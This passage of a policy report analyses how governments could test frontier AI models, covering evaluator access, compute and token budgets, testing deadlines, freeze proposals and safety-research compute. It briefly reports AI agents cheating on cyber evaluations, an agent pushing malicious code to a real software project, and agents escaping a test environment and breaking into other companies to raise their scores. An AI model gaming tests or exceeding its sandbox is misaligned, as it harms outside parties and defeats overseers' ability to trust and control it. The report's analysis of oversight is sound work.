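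The agreement did include some protection. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result than if it could refuse publication. A government evaluator might also be able to show ministers the full evidence in confidence, but METR's agreement with Anthropic did not involve a government.

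Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

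Gyges's point about authority still stands, although he made it a month before Anthropic announced the details. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law lets those supervisors stay even when the bank would prefer them to leave.

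His objection about staff numbers is a weaker argument for state machines, because a government would also need skilled people to use them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders cannot easily repeat a test that METR ran with Anthropic's internal tools, but if a test uses an open-weight model on a public machine, another team can rerun it on exactly the same weights.

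Embedded evaluators are clearly better than the state's own machines for checking how a company behaves. They are a poor choice for classified tests, since the questions would end up on the developer's computers. A government could use both, sending its own staff into the companies and keeping its classified tests for models whose weights it holds. In either case it would need a legal right of access to continue after a developer, or the developer's government, asked it to stop.

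## How much compute it takes to test a frontier model

A government that runs a frontier model on its own machine has enough compute for testing if the chips can hold the model in memory and finish all the test runs before the developer releases it. A machine with enough memory can still be too slow, for example if it takes two months to run tests that had to finish in one.

Isambard-AI is a convenient example because its specifications are public. It has 5,448 chips with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each. The calculations assume that AISI already has the model's weights, which it often would not.

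### Fitting the model in memory

Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes. Suppose a model has 5 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. The weights then need

5,000 gigabytes ÷ 96 gigabytes per chip ≈ 52 chips.

The chips also need working memory, because a model stores intermediate results for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them every time it adds a new one. Doubling the memory to allow for this means one copy of the model needs 104 chips, or 26 of Isambard-AI's nodes. The whole machine would hold about 52 copies.

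The table varies the assumed model size. One row uses a real model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released with open weights in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits (half a byte) each. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

| Model | Weights (terabytes) | Chips for weights alone | Chips with working memory | Copies on all of Isambard-AI |
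|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 | 10 | 21 | 260 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 | 16 | 33 | 170 |
| 5 trillion, 1 byte each | 5 | 52 | 104 | 52 |
| 5 trillion, 2 bytes each | 10 | 104 | 208 | 26 |
| 20 trillion, 1 byte each | 20 | 208 | 417 | 13 |

Doubling the memory is only a rule of thumb, because the working memory needed depends on how many test runs share a copy of the model and how long they get. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists a configuration in which 24 of the model's 93 layers store more data as a conversation grows. At two bytes per stored number, a conversation that filled the model's limit of about a million tokens would need 26 to 29 gigabytes. A dozen such conversations would fit easily in the space the table allows, but a hundred would need almost twice as much memory as the weights.

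SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more chips, about twice the number in the table. With more chips, the model can serve more requests at once. Even at 64 chips per copy, Isambard-AI would hold 85 copies.

Memory is therefore not much of a constraint if AISI can use the whole machine, but it could become one if AISI has only a small share. A tenth of the machine, or 545 chips, would hold five copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model but only one copy of a model four times as large.

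### How many tokens a day

To process one token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for any given token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or just under 4%. At a similar ratio, the 5-trillion-parameter model would use about 200 billion, which means 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At Isambard-AI's 8-bit peak speed, the whole machine could process

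10.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token) = 27 million tokens per second,

or 2.3 trillion tokens a day.

No real test would come close to that. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to fetch weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators reduce this delay by processing many conversations together, so that each weight fetched serves several of them. But every conversation takes up working memory, and a model that uses different weights for different tokens needs many conversations before this saves much time. The chips holding one copy of the model also have to exchange results over the network at every step. Agents add further delays, because the model has to wait while a program runs or a simulated computer responds.

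No one has published a measurement of how fast Isambard-AI runs a model this large. At 5% of its peak performance, it would process about 117 billion tokens a day, and at 1%, about 23 billion. Both percentages are assumptions, and much of what follows depends on which is closer to the real figure.

Evaluators' token counts partly make up for this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the model reads as well as everything it writes. An agent rereads its earlier work at each step, so the same text can be counted hundreds of times. If the machine has kept the intermediate results, rereading takes little new arithmetic, and 100 million tokens of an agent test can require far less computation than 100 million tokens of new writing.

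Adding chips lets a tester do more runs at once but does little to speed up any single run. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot's own service produced about 62 tokens a second when the model came out. At that speed, one run can generate about 5.4 million tokens a day, or about 160 million in 30 days.

### What tests have cost

The best recent figures come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI built it with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for the two OpenAI models that solved it:

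| Model | Completed runs, all successful | Median time | Median cost of model usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra therefore cost roughly $2,000. They would have taken nearly eight days if done one after another, but AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, so it must have done several at once.

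Those prices are for a service that many customers share, whereas a government hosting its own copy would pay for the chips even when they were idle. If GPT-6.2 Astra were the size of the 5-trillion-parameter example, keeping 104 chips for 15.4 hours would take 1,600 chip-hours and cost $4,000 at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. About 24 runs would have to share the copy, without slowing one another down, to reduce the cost to $168 each. For a handful of runs, a developer's API is therefore much cheaper than a private copy, and the government would be paying extra for privacy and control.

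Prices are also a poor measure of compute. In July 2026 AISI found that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Opus cost roughly 70 times as much as DeepSeek because of differences in model size, efficiency and each company's pricing, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributes.

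A whole programme of tests uses far more compute than one cyber range. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. They published the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the maximum tokens per attempt. Multiplying these gives an upper limit of 73 billion tokens, over 4,340 attempts, for a single model that took every test, and about 509 billion tokens for all the models together. Actual use was lower, since many attempts ended early when the model succeeded or kept submitting the same answer.

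The 73 billion tokens would cost about $62,000 at Opus's rate of 85 cents per million. Processing them on all of Isambard-AI would take 15 hours at 5% of its peak speed, or three days at 1%.

### Why testers cannot just use fewer tokens

McFadyen and colleagues set their token limits between ten and a thousand times higher than usual because a lower limit can make a model look weaker than it is. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. No model completed "The Last Ones", an earlier and easier cyber range, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code it has written.

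In cyber tests, setting the token limit too low could cause an error large enough to change a decision about release. AISI measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, that estimate rose from around 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. A government that tested with the lower limit might judge a model harmless when a well-funded attacker could use it to complete much longer tasks.

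Token limits for these tests will probably have to keep rising. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. It had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can do was doubling every 4.7 months. Together, these findings suggest that the number of tokens needed to test a model at the edge of its ability would grow three- to sixfold a year, faster than the world's computing capacity.

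Newer models may offset some of this by wasting fewer tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at about 40% of its predecessor's cost. But this saving applies to a fixed test, and testers have to move on to harder tests once models solve the old ones every time.

### What multiplies the bill

Testers repeat each task because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Twelve successes in twelve attempts, as on Zero Energy, give 95% confidence that the true success rate is above 78%. With six successes in six attempts, that lower bound would be only 61%. Detecting rare behaviour takes many more runs. If a model sabotages its work in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $168 a run, testing a single scenario that many times costs about $50,000.

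The release version of a model, a version without safeguards and perhaps a fine-tuned version each need their own set of runs. The table shows how the total grows, based on McFadyen and colleagues' limits, Opus's rate per token and 5% of peak speed.

| Programme | Tokens, at most | Cost | All of Isambard-AI | A tenth of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at every task | 9 billion | $8,000 | 2 hours | 19 hours |
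| Five attempts at every task | 46 billion | $39,000 | 9 hours | 4 days |
| The full programme for one model | 73 billion | $62,000 | 15 hours | 6 days |
| The same for three versions of the model | 219 billion | $186,000 | 2 days | 19 days |
| Two models at once, three versions of each | 438 billion | $373,000 | 4 days | 38 days |
| The same with tasks ten times as long | 4.4 trillion | $3.7 million | 38 days | More than a year |

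(The full programme has more than five attempts at most tasks because McFadyen and colleagues ran the non-cyber ones twice over, with and without telling the model whether its answers were right.)

Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026, so a tester may have to evaluate several at once. A tester that could handle the year's models if they arrived evenly spaced might still miss the deadline for most of those that arrive together.

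Fine-tuning itself needs little computing time but a lot of memory. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running a model. Retraining the 5-trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, a large set of examples for this purpose, would take around 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But standard methods for retraining every weight need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because they store corrections and running averages alongside the weights. The total is 80 terabytes, which would take about 830 chips to hold, more than a tenth of the chips in Isambard-AI. At the per-chip speed of the main *Apertus* run, those 830 chips would finish the training in about eight minutes.

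A tester could avoid most of the memory problem by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. This usually works well, but full retraining might reveal more.

### Stopping early

Testers can save compute by ending a test once they know the answer. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a free tool that tracks results during a test and estimates the range in which a model's true score probably lies. It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Tasks with results that remain uncertain run to the planned end.

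The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, describes an evaluation of 200 questions with ten repeats each, or 2,000 trials. Across nine settings, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the trials, leaving between 60 and 860, without changing the conclusions.

The tool would probably save less on agent tests. AISI tried it on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which have separate questions with fairly short answers. An agent test with five attempts per task has much less repetition to cut than one with ten. The tool also needs more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because one rare success may be what the tester is looking for. And token use may fall by less than the number of trials, since the trials that remain may well be the longest.

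Even so, using the free software to cut only half the tokens would shorten the two-model programme on a tenth of Isambard-AI from 38 days to 19, as much as doubling the number of chips would.

### The American 30-day window

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release. Security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The government then asks participating developers for access to covered models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", the organisations selected to get them early (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished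 the framework by its August deadline. The framework covers only cyber tests.

Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer could offer less. AISI's Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. In four days, a tenth of Isambard-AI running at 5% of peak would process 47 billion tokens, just under two-thirds of the full programme for one model. The whole machine would process ten times as many. For work that can run in parallel, a week's delay in handing over a model can reduce the amount of testing as much as losing a large part of the tester's chips.

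Staff also need part of the window for work that doesn't use chips, such as connecting the model to the tests, finding out why runs failed, and writing up the results. If that took half of a 30-day window, the two-model programme would have 15 days of running time and would need about a quarter of Isambard-AI, or some 1,400 chips. But if the machine achieved only 1% of its peak speed, the same programme would need 6,800 chips, which is more than Isambard-AI has. AISI could easily narrow this range by timing a large open-weight model on the machine in advance.

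A deadline matters more when a release depends on the test. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI had not finished in time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI regularly ran out of time, developers could regularly release models before testing was complete.

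Khan's point about OpenAI's proposal also applies to the executive order. Because the order is voluntary, a developer that has waited 30 days has even less reason to wait for a late result. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company that expected a bad result would also benefit if the test ran late, and could help delay it by tightly limiting how many requests per minute testers can send to the model.

Anthropic proposed a stricter system a few days later, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. If developers also had to wait for the result, a shortage of testing capacity would delay releases instead of letting untested models through. That would be safer, but it would put the government under pressure to shorten its tests. Under either proposal, a legislature that wanted the tests to be effective would have to pay for enough capacity to test several models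 at once.

### Whether chips, staff or access run out first

Evaluators of closed models run out of access before they run out of money, as AISI did in September 2026. The full programme for one model would cost about $62,000 at Opus's rate. Even CAISI, whose whole 2026 budget was about $15 million, could pay that several times a year.

Once a tester has access, skilled staff are usually scarcer than chips. Constantin reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It still contained a misconfiguration. AISI has not published the labour cost. If just four people worked on it at £100,000 a year each, their time would have cost about £167,000, roughly 100 times the cost of the model usage for all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI can reuse the range for other companies'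 models, but it will need a harder test to tell the best ones apart. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Testers also have to check what the models did, because a score alone doesn't show whether a model cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A person would need 50 hours to read the output of a run that produces a million tokens of new text, or about 750,000 words. Testers therefore use other AI models to pick out the passages that need attention, which saves staff time but uses more compute.

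A security incident can also make it unsafe to continue testing, even when an evaluator has as many chips as before. During a cyber test that summer, an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project. The AI Security Institute stopped all related evaluations, cut off its staff's access to the most capable models, and reviewed 122 runs using automated scanning and expert analysis.

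The United States could get more staff from outside. The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have technical staff, secure facilities and defence contracts, and do not depend on AI developers for money. The Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would take extra time, which is awkward in a 30-day window.

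Chips become the main constraint when a government has the weights but only a small reserved share of a machine, or when several models arrive together. They will also matter more as tasks get longer. With tasks ten times as long, the two-model programme would need about two and a half Isambard-AIs to finish in 15 days, even at 5% of peak speed. Some runs might not finish in that time on any number of machines, because a test ten times as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would take nearly 18 days.

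## What a freeze would stop and where safety research could continue

A freeze would relieve testers of release deadlines, because developers would have no new frontier models to launch. But it could also deprive safety researchers of chips or access to models, depending on what it stopped. Some proposals would leave companies with far more compute for safety research than any public machine could offer, while others would leave them with none.

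### From pacing to freezing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. They wanted governments to prepare so that slowing down would be possible later. The statement did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

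In a September letter, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Under a purely voluntary framework, the companies would decide how many of their chips and staff went to safety research.

IFP proposed an if-then version of pacing in August. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new uses of AI, making models safer or preparing society for AI's effects. IFP thinks that under this policy AI might still improve much faster than it does today. It wants CAISI to plan the transfer of researchers and compute in advance, including how to keep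 the companies commercially viable.

A freeze could give safety researchers more chips and colleagues without requiring them to leave their companies. But an international freeze would need ways to check how other countries use their chips, and IFP says that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology for doing so. IFP warns that without better technology, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

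A government that had to act before the technology was ready would probably choose a blunter rule. People use "freeze" or "pause" for at least five different rules.

| Rule | Chips left for safety work | Staff and models | Need for public machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier training | Nearly all, including those that training had used | Company safety teams keep their models and tools | Low |
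| All company compute serves customers | None inside frontier companies | Company researchers lose their chips; outsiders keep API access | High, but only open-weight models are certain to be available |
| Only older models may do AI research | All | Staff keep everything except their best AI assistants | Low |
| International limit on training size | Those that inspectors can monitor | Existing models keep running; some research becomes illegal | Moderate, and the limits apply to public machines too |
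| Shutdown of data centres | Only those at exempt sites | Staff may have nowhere to run their models | High, if governments exempt public machines |

### Making companies serve only their customers

A week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, set out four options for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring frontier companies to use their compute only to run inference for outside customers and to leave any remaining chips idle.

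Such a rule is fairly easy to check and lets companies keep earning money, but it would restrict their safety teams. A company's own researchers could not use its chips to fine-tune a model, inspect its internals or retrain it to fix a dangerous weakness. Outside testers count as customers, so AISI could still run its question sets and agent tests over an API. If the rule covered only frontier companies, universities, cloud companies and governments could still run and alter open-weight models on their own chips.

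Public machines would therefore be most useful under this kind of freeze. A company's safety researchers could copy the weights to a public supercomputer and continue their work there if the company agreed and the machine was secure enough. They could also use rented chips if the rule allowed it.

The AI Futures Project would like a pause to include an allowance for safety research, but admits this would be more complicated. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and even genuine safety research can make models more capable. For example, a better way of getting a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. The group regards the 100% rule as a stopgap. It also expects some progress to continue anyway, because companies might build up training data for later use and their engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

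### Floors for customers and safety research

The group's next option is a slowdown instead of a full freeze. For example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. They could use the remaining 5% for anything, including better models. Some safety research also improves capabilities, so the group's forecasts count this split as 10% of compute going to capabilities.

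A 25% floor would set aside 435,000 of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had in December 2025, or 80 times the compute of Isambard-AI. The group suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if a company effectively spent it all on capabilities. At OpenAI, that would still be 87,000 H100e, or 16 times Isambard-AI.

A company using these chips would by default publish all its results and code, with exceptions agreed in advance for code that would reveal a model's design. This rule is meant to save regulators from deciding what counts as safety research, because a company that used the chips to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The company's researchers could ask independent auditors to approve further redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any progress on capabilities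 was published.

But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, so the research would be about models unlike the ones they sell. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and is unsure how much openness is best. It recommends pilots now, with floors of 5–20%.

Companies could also meet the floor by donating compute to safety nonprofits. Even 1% of a large developer's compute would be a lot for outside researchers, and the government would not need to own any machines. But the donated chips might still belong to a frontier company or its cloud provider, which would make them less suitable for secret tests.

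### Limiting the AI models that do research

Another of the group's options restricts the AI systems that help with research, rather than the chips. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. In early December 2026 they could use Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, but not this autumn's models. They could still train new models, but the rule would slow them down more as AI took over more of the research.

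Safety teams would keep their chips and staff but might lose their best AI assistants. A company that used AI to grade answers or search transcripts, as AISI does, would have to rely on older models. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. A public supercomputer would add chips but would not give safety teams newer assistants.

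In the long run, the group prefers a limit on risk. Independent assessors with access to the companies would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might cap it at around 1% a month. Companies could choose how to stay below the cap. The group admits that this would reward lowering near-term risk more than long-run alignment research. Governments could pay for some of that neglected research and run it on public machines, even without a freeze.

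A purely American freeze would probably be short. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would catch up about a year after the freeze began. Setting up Isambard-AI took longer than that, so the government would have to rely on machines it already had.

### What Plan A allows

The same group released "AI 2040: Plan A" on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until about 2040. One of its supplements, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, covers where research would run.

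The plan divides data centres into two kinds. Inference centres would only run approved models, for chatbots and most other uses. Training and experiments would take place in research centres, which technology companies would still own and operate, with American and Chinese auditors monitoring them. Anyone could buy compute in a research centre and experiment on partly trained frontier models, with the same access as the developer's own staff.

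During a freeze, most safety research would run on company-owned machines, but researchers outside the companies could also take part. The AI Futures Project expects this to let more alignment researchers work on the latest models, since most people with the right skills are outside the leading companies. A government could pay for these researchers' time in a research centre without needing its own supercomputer.

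Researchers would have to use the models where they are kept, because the plan is designed to stop weights from leaking. It limits the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second, shared among all users, and copies everything that leaves to a public database. At that speed, a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take 18 days to transfer out, even if nothing else were being sent. A public supercomputer would probably have to become a research centre, with the same auditors and limits, before it could be used to work on frontier weights.

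In the group's scenario, the two governments also ban compute-intensive AI research for about six months in 2029. According to the supplement, no new safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) would be necessary during such a ban, because nobody would be developing new models. But researchers would still need to experiment on existing models if they hoped to solve alignment before training resumed. Small experiments would presumably be legal.

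The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes about which research to prohibit. In an example it takes from the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on models that keep learning as they work. Such models could be very valuable, but they might acquire new abilities after testers had declared them safe. Moving the research to government-controlled compute would not settle whether to allow it.

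### What MIRI's draft treaty allows

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants a stricter halt because it thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), four of its researchers drafted a treaty that limits training by the number of operations. The last column below shows how quickly Isambard-AI would reach each limit at the speed of the main *Apertus* run.

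| Rule in the draft treaty | Limit (FLOP) | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs inspectors' approval | 10²² | 1.6 hours |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 16 hours |
| Ban on any training run | 10²⁴ | 7 days |

Public machines would get no special treatment. Governments would have to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100e and open it to inspection, and the proposal lists "every supercomputer" as an example. Companies could keep their chips and run existing models on them under inspection. If inspectors could not verify what a machine was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

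A good deal of safety research could continue within these limits. Testing existing models involves no training. Fully retraining a 5-trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 1% of the compute that requires approval. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for larger safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but either the United States or China could veto an exception.

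The treaty's restrictions on research could hinder safety work more than its limits on training. It would restrict research into any improvement in training methods that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence. Officials would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring, and some alignment research could fall into either group.

Inspectors might also slow the connections between chips, so that a data centre could run models but not easily train them. This would suit a company that only ran models for customers but hamper researchers who needed to fine-tune a large model. Safety research would then need a few sites with full-speed connections and permanent inspectors. A public supercomputer could be a good choice, since its operator has no model to sell. A national laboratory that does classified work would be a poor choice,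 because Chinese inspectors would need to visit.

This halt would also last much longer than a domestic one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect it to last potentially decades, according to the conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. One possible condition for ending it is that the alignment field has had years of success, so safety research would help bring the halt to an end. Governments would have time to build computers for that research, and they could hire some of the capabilities researchers whose work had become illegal. The paper cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

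### Switching data centres off

An international pause without preparation could be even harsher. The AI Futures Project thinks each country might temporarily have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips, because nobody could reliably check how the chips were being used.

A freeze could still leave a lot of compute running. If governments switched off 95% of the world's roughly 50 million H100 equivalents, the other 2.5 million would equal about 460 Isambard-AIs. Safety research would depend on which sites governments exempted. Ministers might exempt public machines first because they already have some control over them, but a few company sites that held frontier models would be more useful to researchers.

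Some politicians have instead proposed a ban on AI data centres. A ban on building new ones would leave existing chips running without giving safety researchers access to any of them. IFP criticises such bans for slowing AI research and denying people new compute for other problems.

### Moving safety research or leaving it in companies

The main argument for moving safety research to public machines is that the rules for companies would be easier to check. If companies were only allowed to serve customers, an auditor would not have to decide whether each internal experiment was really about safety. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research, including full-time auditors inside companies, AI review of their code and monitoring software on employees' computers. Companies with no research programme might need less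 of this checking. A company also could not use an allowance for safety research to get ahead of the others.

But it would still be hard to tell safety research from capabilities research on the public machine. Scher cites a study of the advances in training methods behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those advances took less than 8 H100e to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the speed of the main *Apertus* run, that is about 900 chip-hours, less than a tenth of a Gateway award on Isambard-AI. A public machine open to hundreds of projects could easily end up hosting banned research, so its operators would need to check projects too.

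The argument for leaving safety research in companies is that they already have the models, the tools and most of the people. MIRI's drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, whereas AISI has just over 100. Adapting a company's research software to different chips could take up much of a short freeze. Each new copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft. And some safety work, such as using AI models to monitor what other models do for customers, has to stay with the service it protects.

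Leaving safety research in companies seems better under most of these proposals. Publishing the results can keep one company from gaining an advantage, and outsiders could get access through donated compute or Plan A's research centres. The case for moving the research to government-controlled compute is strong if the freeze bars companies from using their own chips for it, or if the government no longer trusts a developer to study its own model.

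### Two partial precedents

The US export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. It stopped people from using models but did not stop companies from training them. Outside safety researchers lost access along with everyone else, whereas a customers-only rule would have kept the API open.

Even public machines that already held the weights might not have helped. Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export, and the draft treaty cites this rule as a precedent for restricting research. An order of this kind could exclude foreign researchers from a company's safety team or a national laboratory, wherever the chips were. A government that wanted safety research to continue would have to exempt these researchers in the order.

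OpenAI imposed its own pause on model training a month later. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios did not report how long the pause lasted or how much training it covered.

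A pause in training would normally leave a safety team with plenty of chips, but in this case investigators lacked access to one of the models involved, an internal prototype more capable than anything OpenAI had released. OpenAI told Nolan that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Investigators could still learn a lot from records of what the agents had done, but without the model they could not change one condition and rerun the test to find out why the agents had done it.

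OpenAI had good reason to be cautious with a model that had just broken out of its test environment. A university supercomputer with hundreds of users and a fast internet connection would have been a worse place to study it than an isolated cluster inside the company. But Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests, so there was also a case for an outside investigation. A public machine could have addressed both concerns only if its operators could disconnect it from the internet and isolate it from other users before the model's weights arrived.

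## How much compute emergency safety research would need

Isambard-AI is big enough for most kinds of safety research, but it could not retrain a frontier model. The table shows how long one example of each kind would occupy all 5,448 of the machine's chips.

| Kind of research | Example | Compute | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on small open models | 1,601 attempts to train away failures such as deception | 800 chip-hours | 9 minutes |
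| Reading a model's internals | Finding interpretable patterns in models with mostly 2 or 9 billion parameters | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 10 hours |
| Fine-tuning a large model | Training a 671-billion-parameter model to reason | 147,000 chip-hours | 27 hours |
| AI agents doing alignment research | 1,000 agents working around the clock | 113 billion tokens a day | The whole machine for as long as they work |
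| Retraining a frontier model | One training run at the scale of late 2026 | 3–4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 44–59 years |

The 10 hours assumes the speed of the main *Apertus* run, and the 44–59 years assumes 40% of the machine's 16-bit peak.

### Small models and model internals

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described AI agents that did alignment research on small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The study covered ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

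Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked as agents on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions, and could not use a stronger model's answers as training data. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

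For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who submitted proposals for seven of the failures. That comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the researchers could not.

The agents produced 1,601 methods. Training took half an hour per method, or about 800 hours in total, on an Nvidia H200, which is as fast as an H100 but has more memory. A single Gateway project on Isambard-AI can get more than ten times as many GPU hours. Renting H200s for the training at $2.50 an hour would cost about $2,000, and scoring the trained models would add to that, but a government does not need a supercomputer for this kind of work.

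Studying a model's internals can take more compute. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that separates a model's activations into patterns, some of which people can interpret. The company reported using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. It also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, so repeating the work would take a lot of storage as well as chips.

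Training a full set of autoencoders for a frontier model would take much more compute than Gemma Scope did, but researchers could start with a few layers. Collecting activations from the 5-trillion-parameter example model over 10 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or two hours on Isambard-AI at 5% of its 8-bit peak. Simpler methods, such as training a small detector to recognise when a model is being deceptive, need few chips beyond those that run the model.

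### Fine-tuning large models

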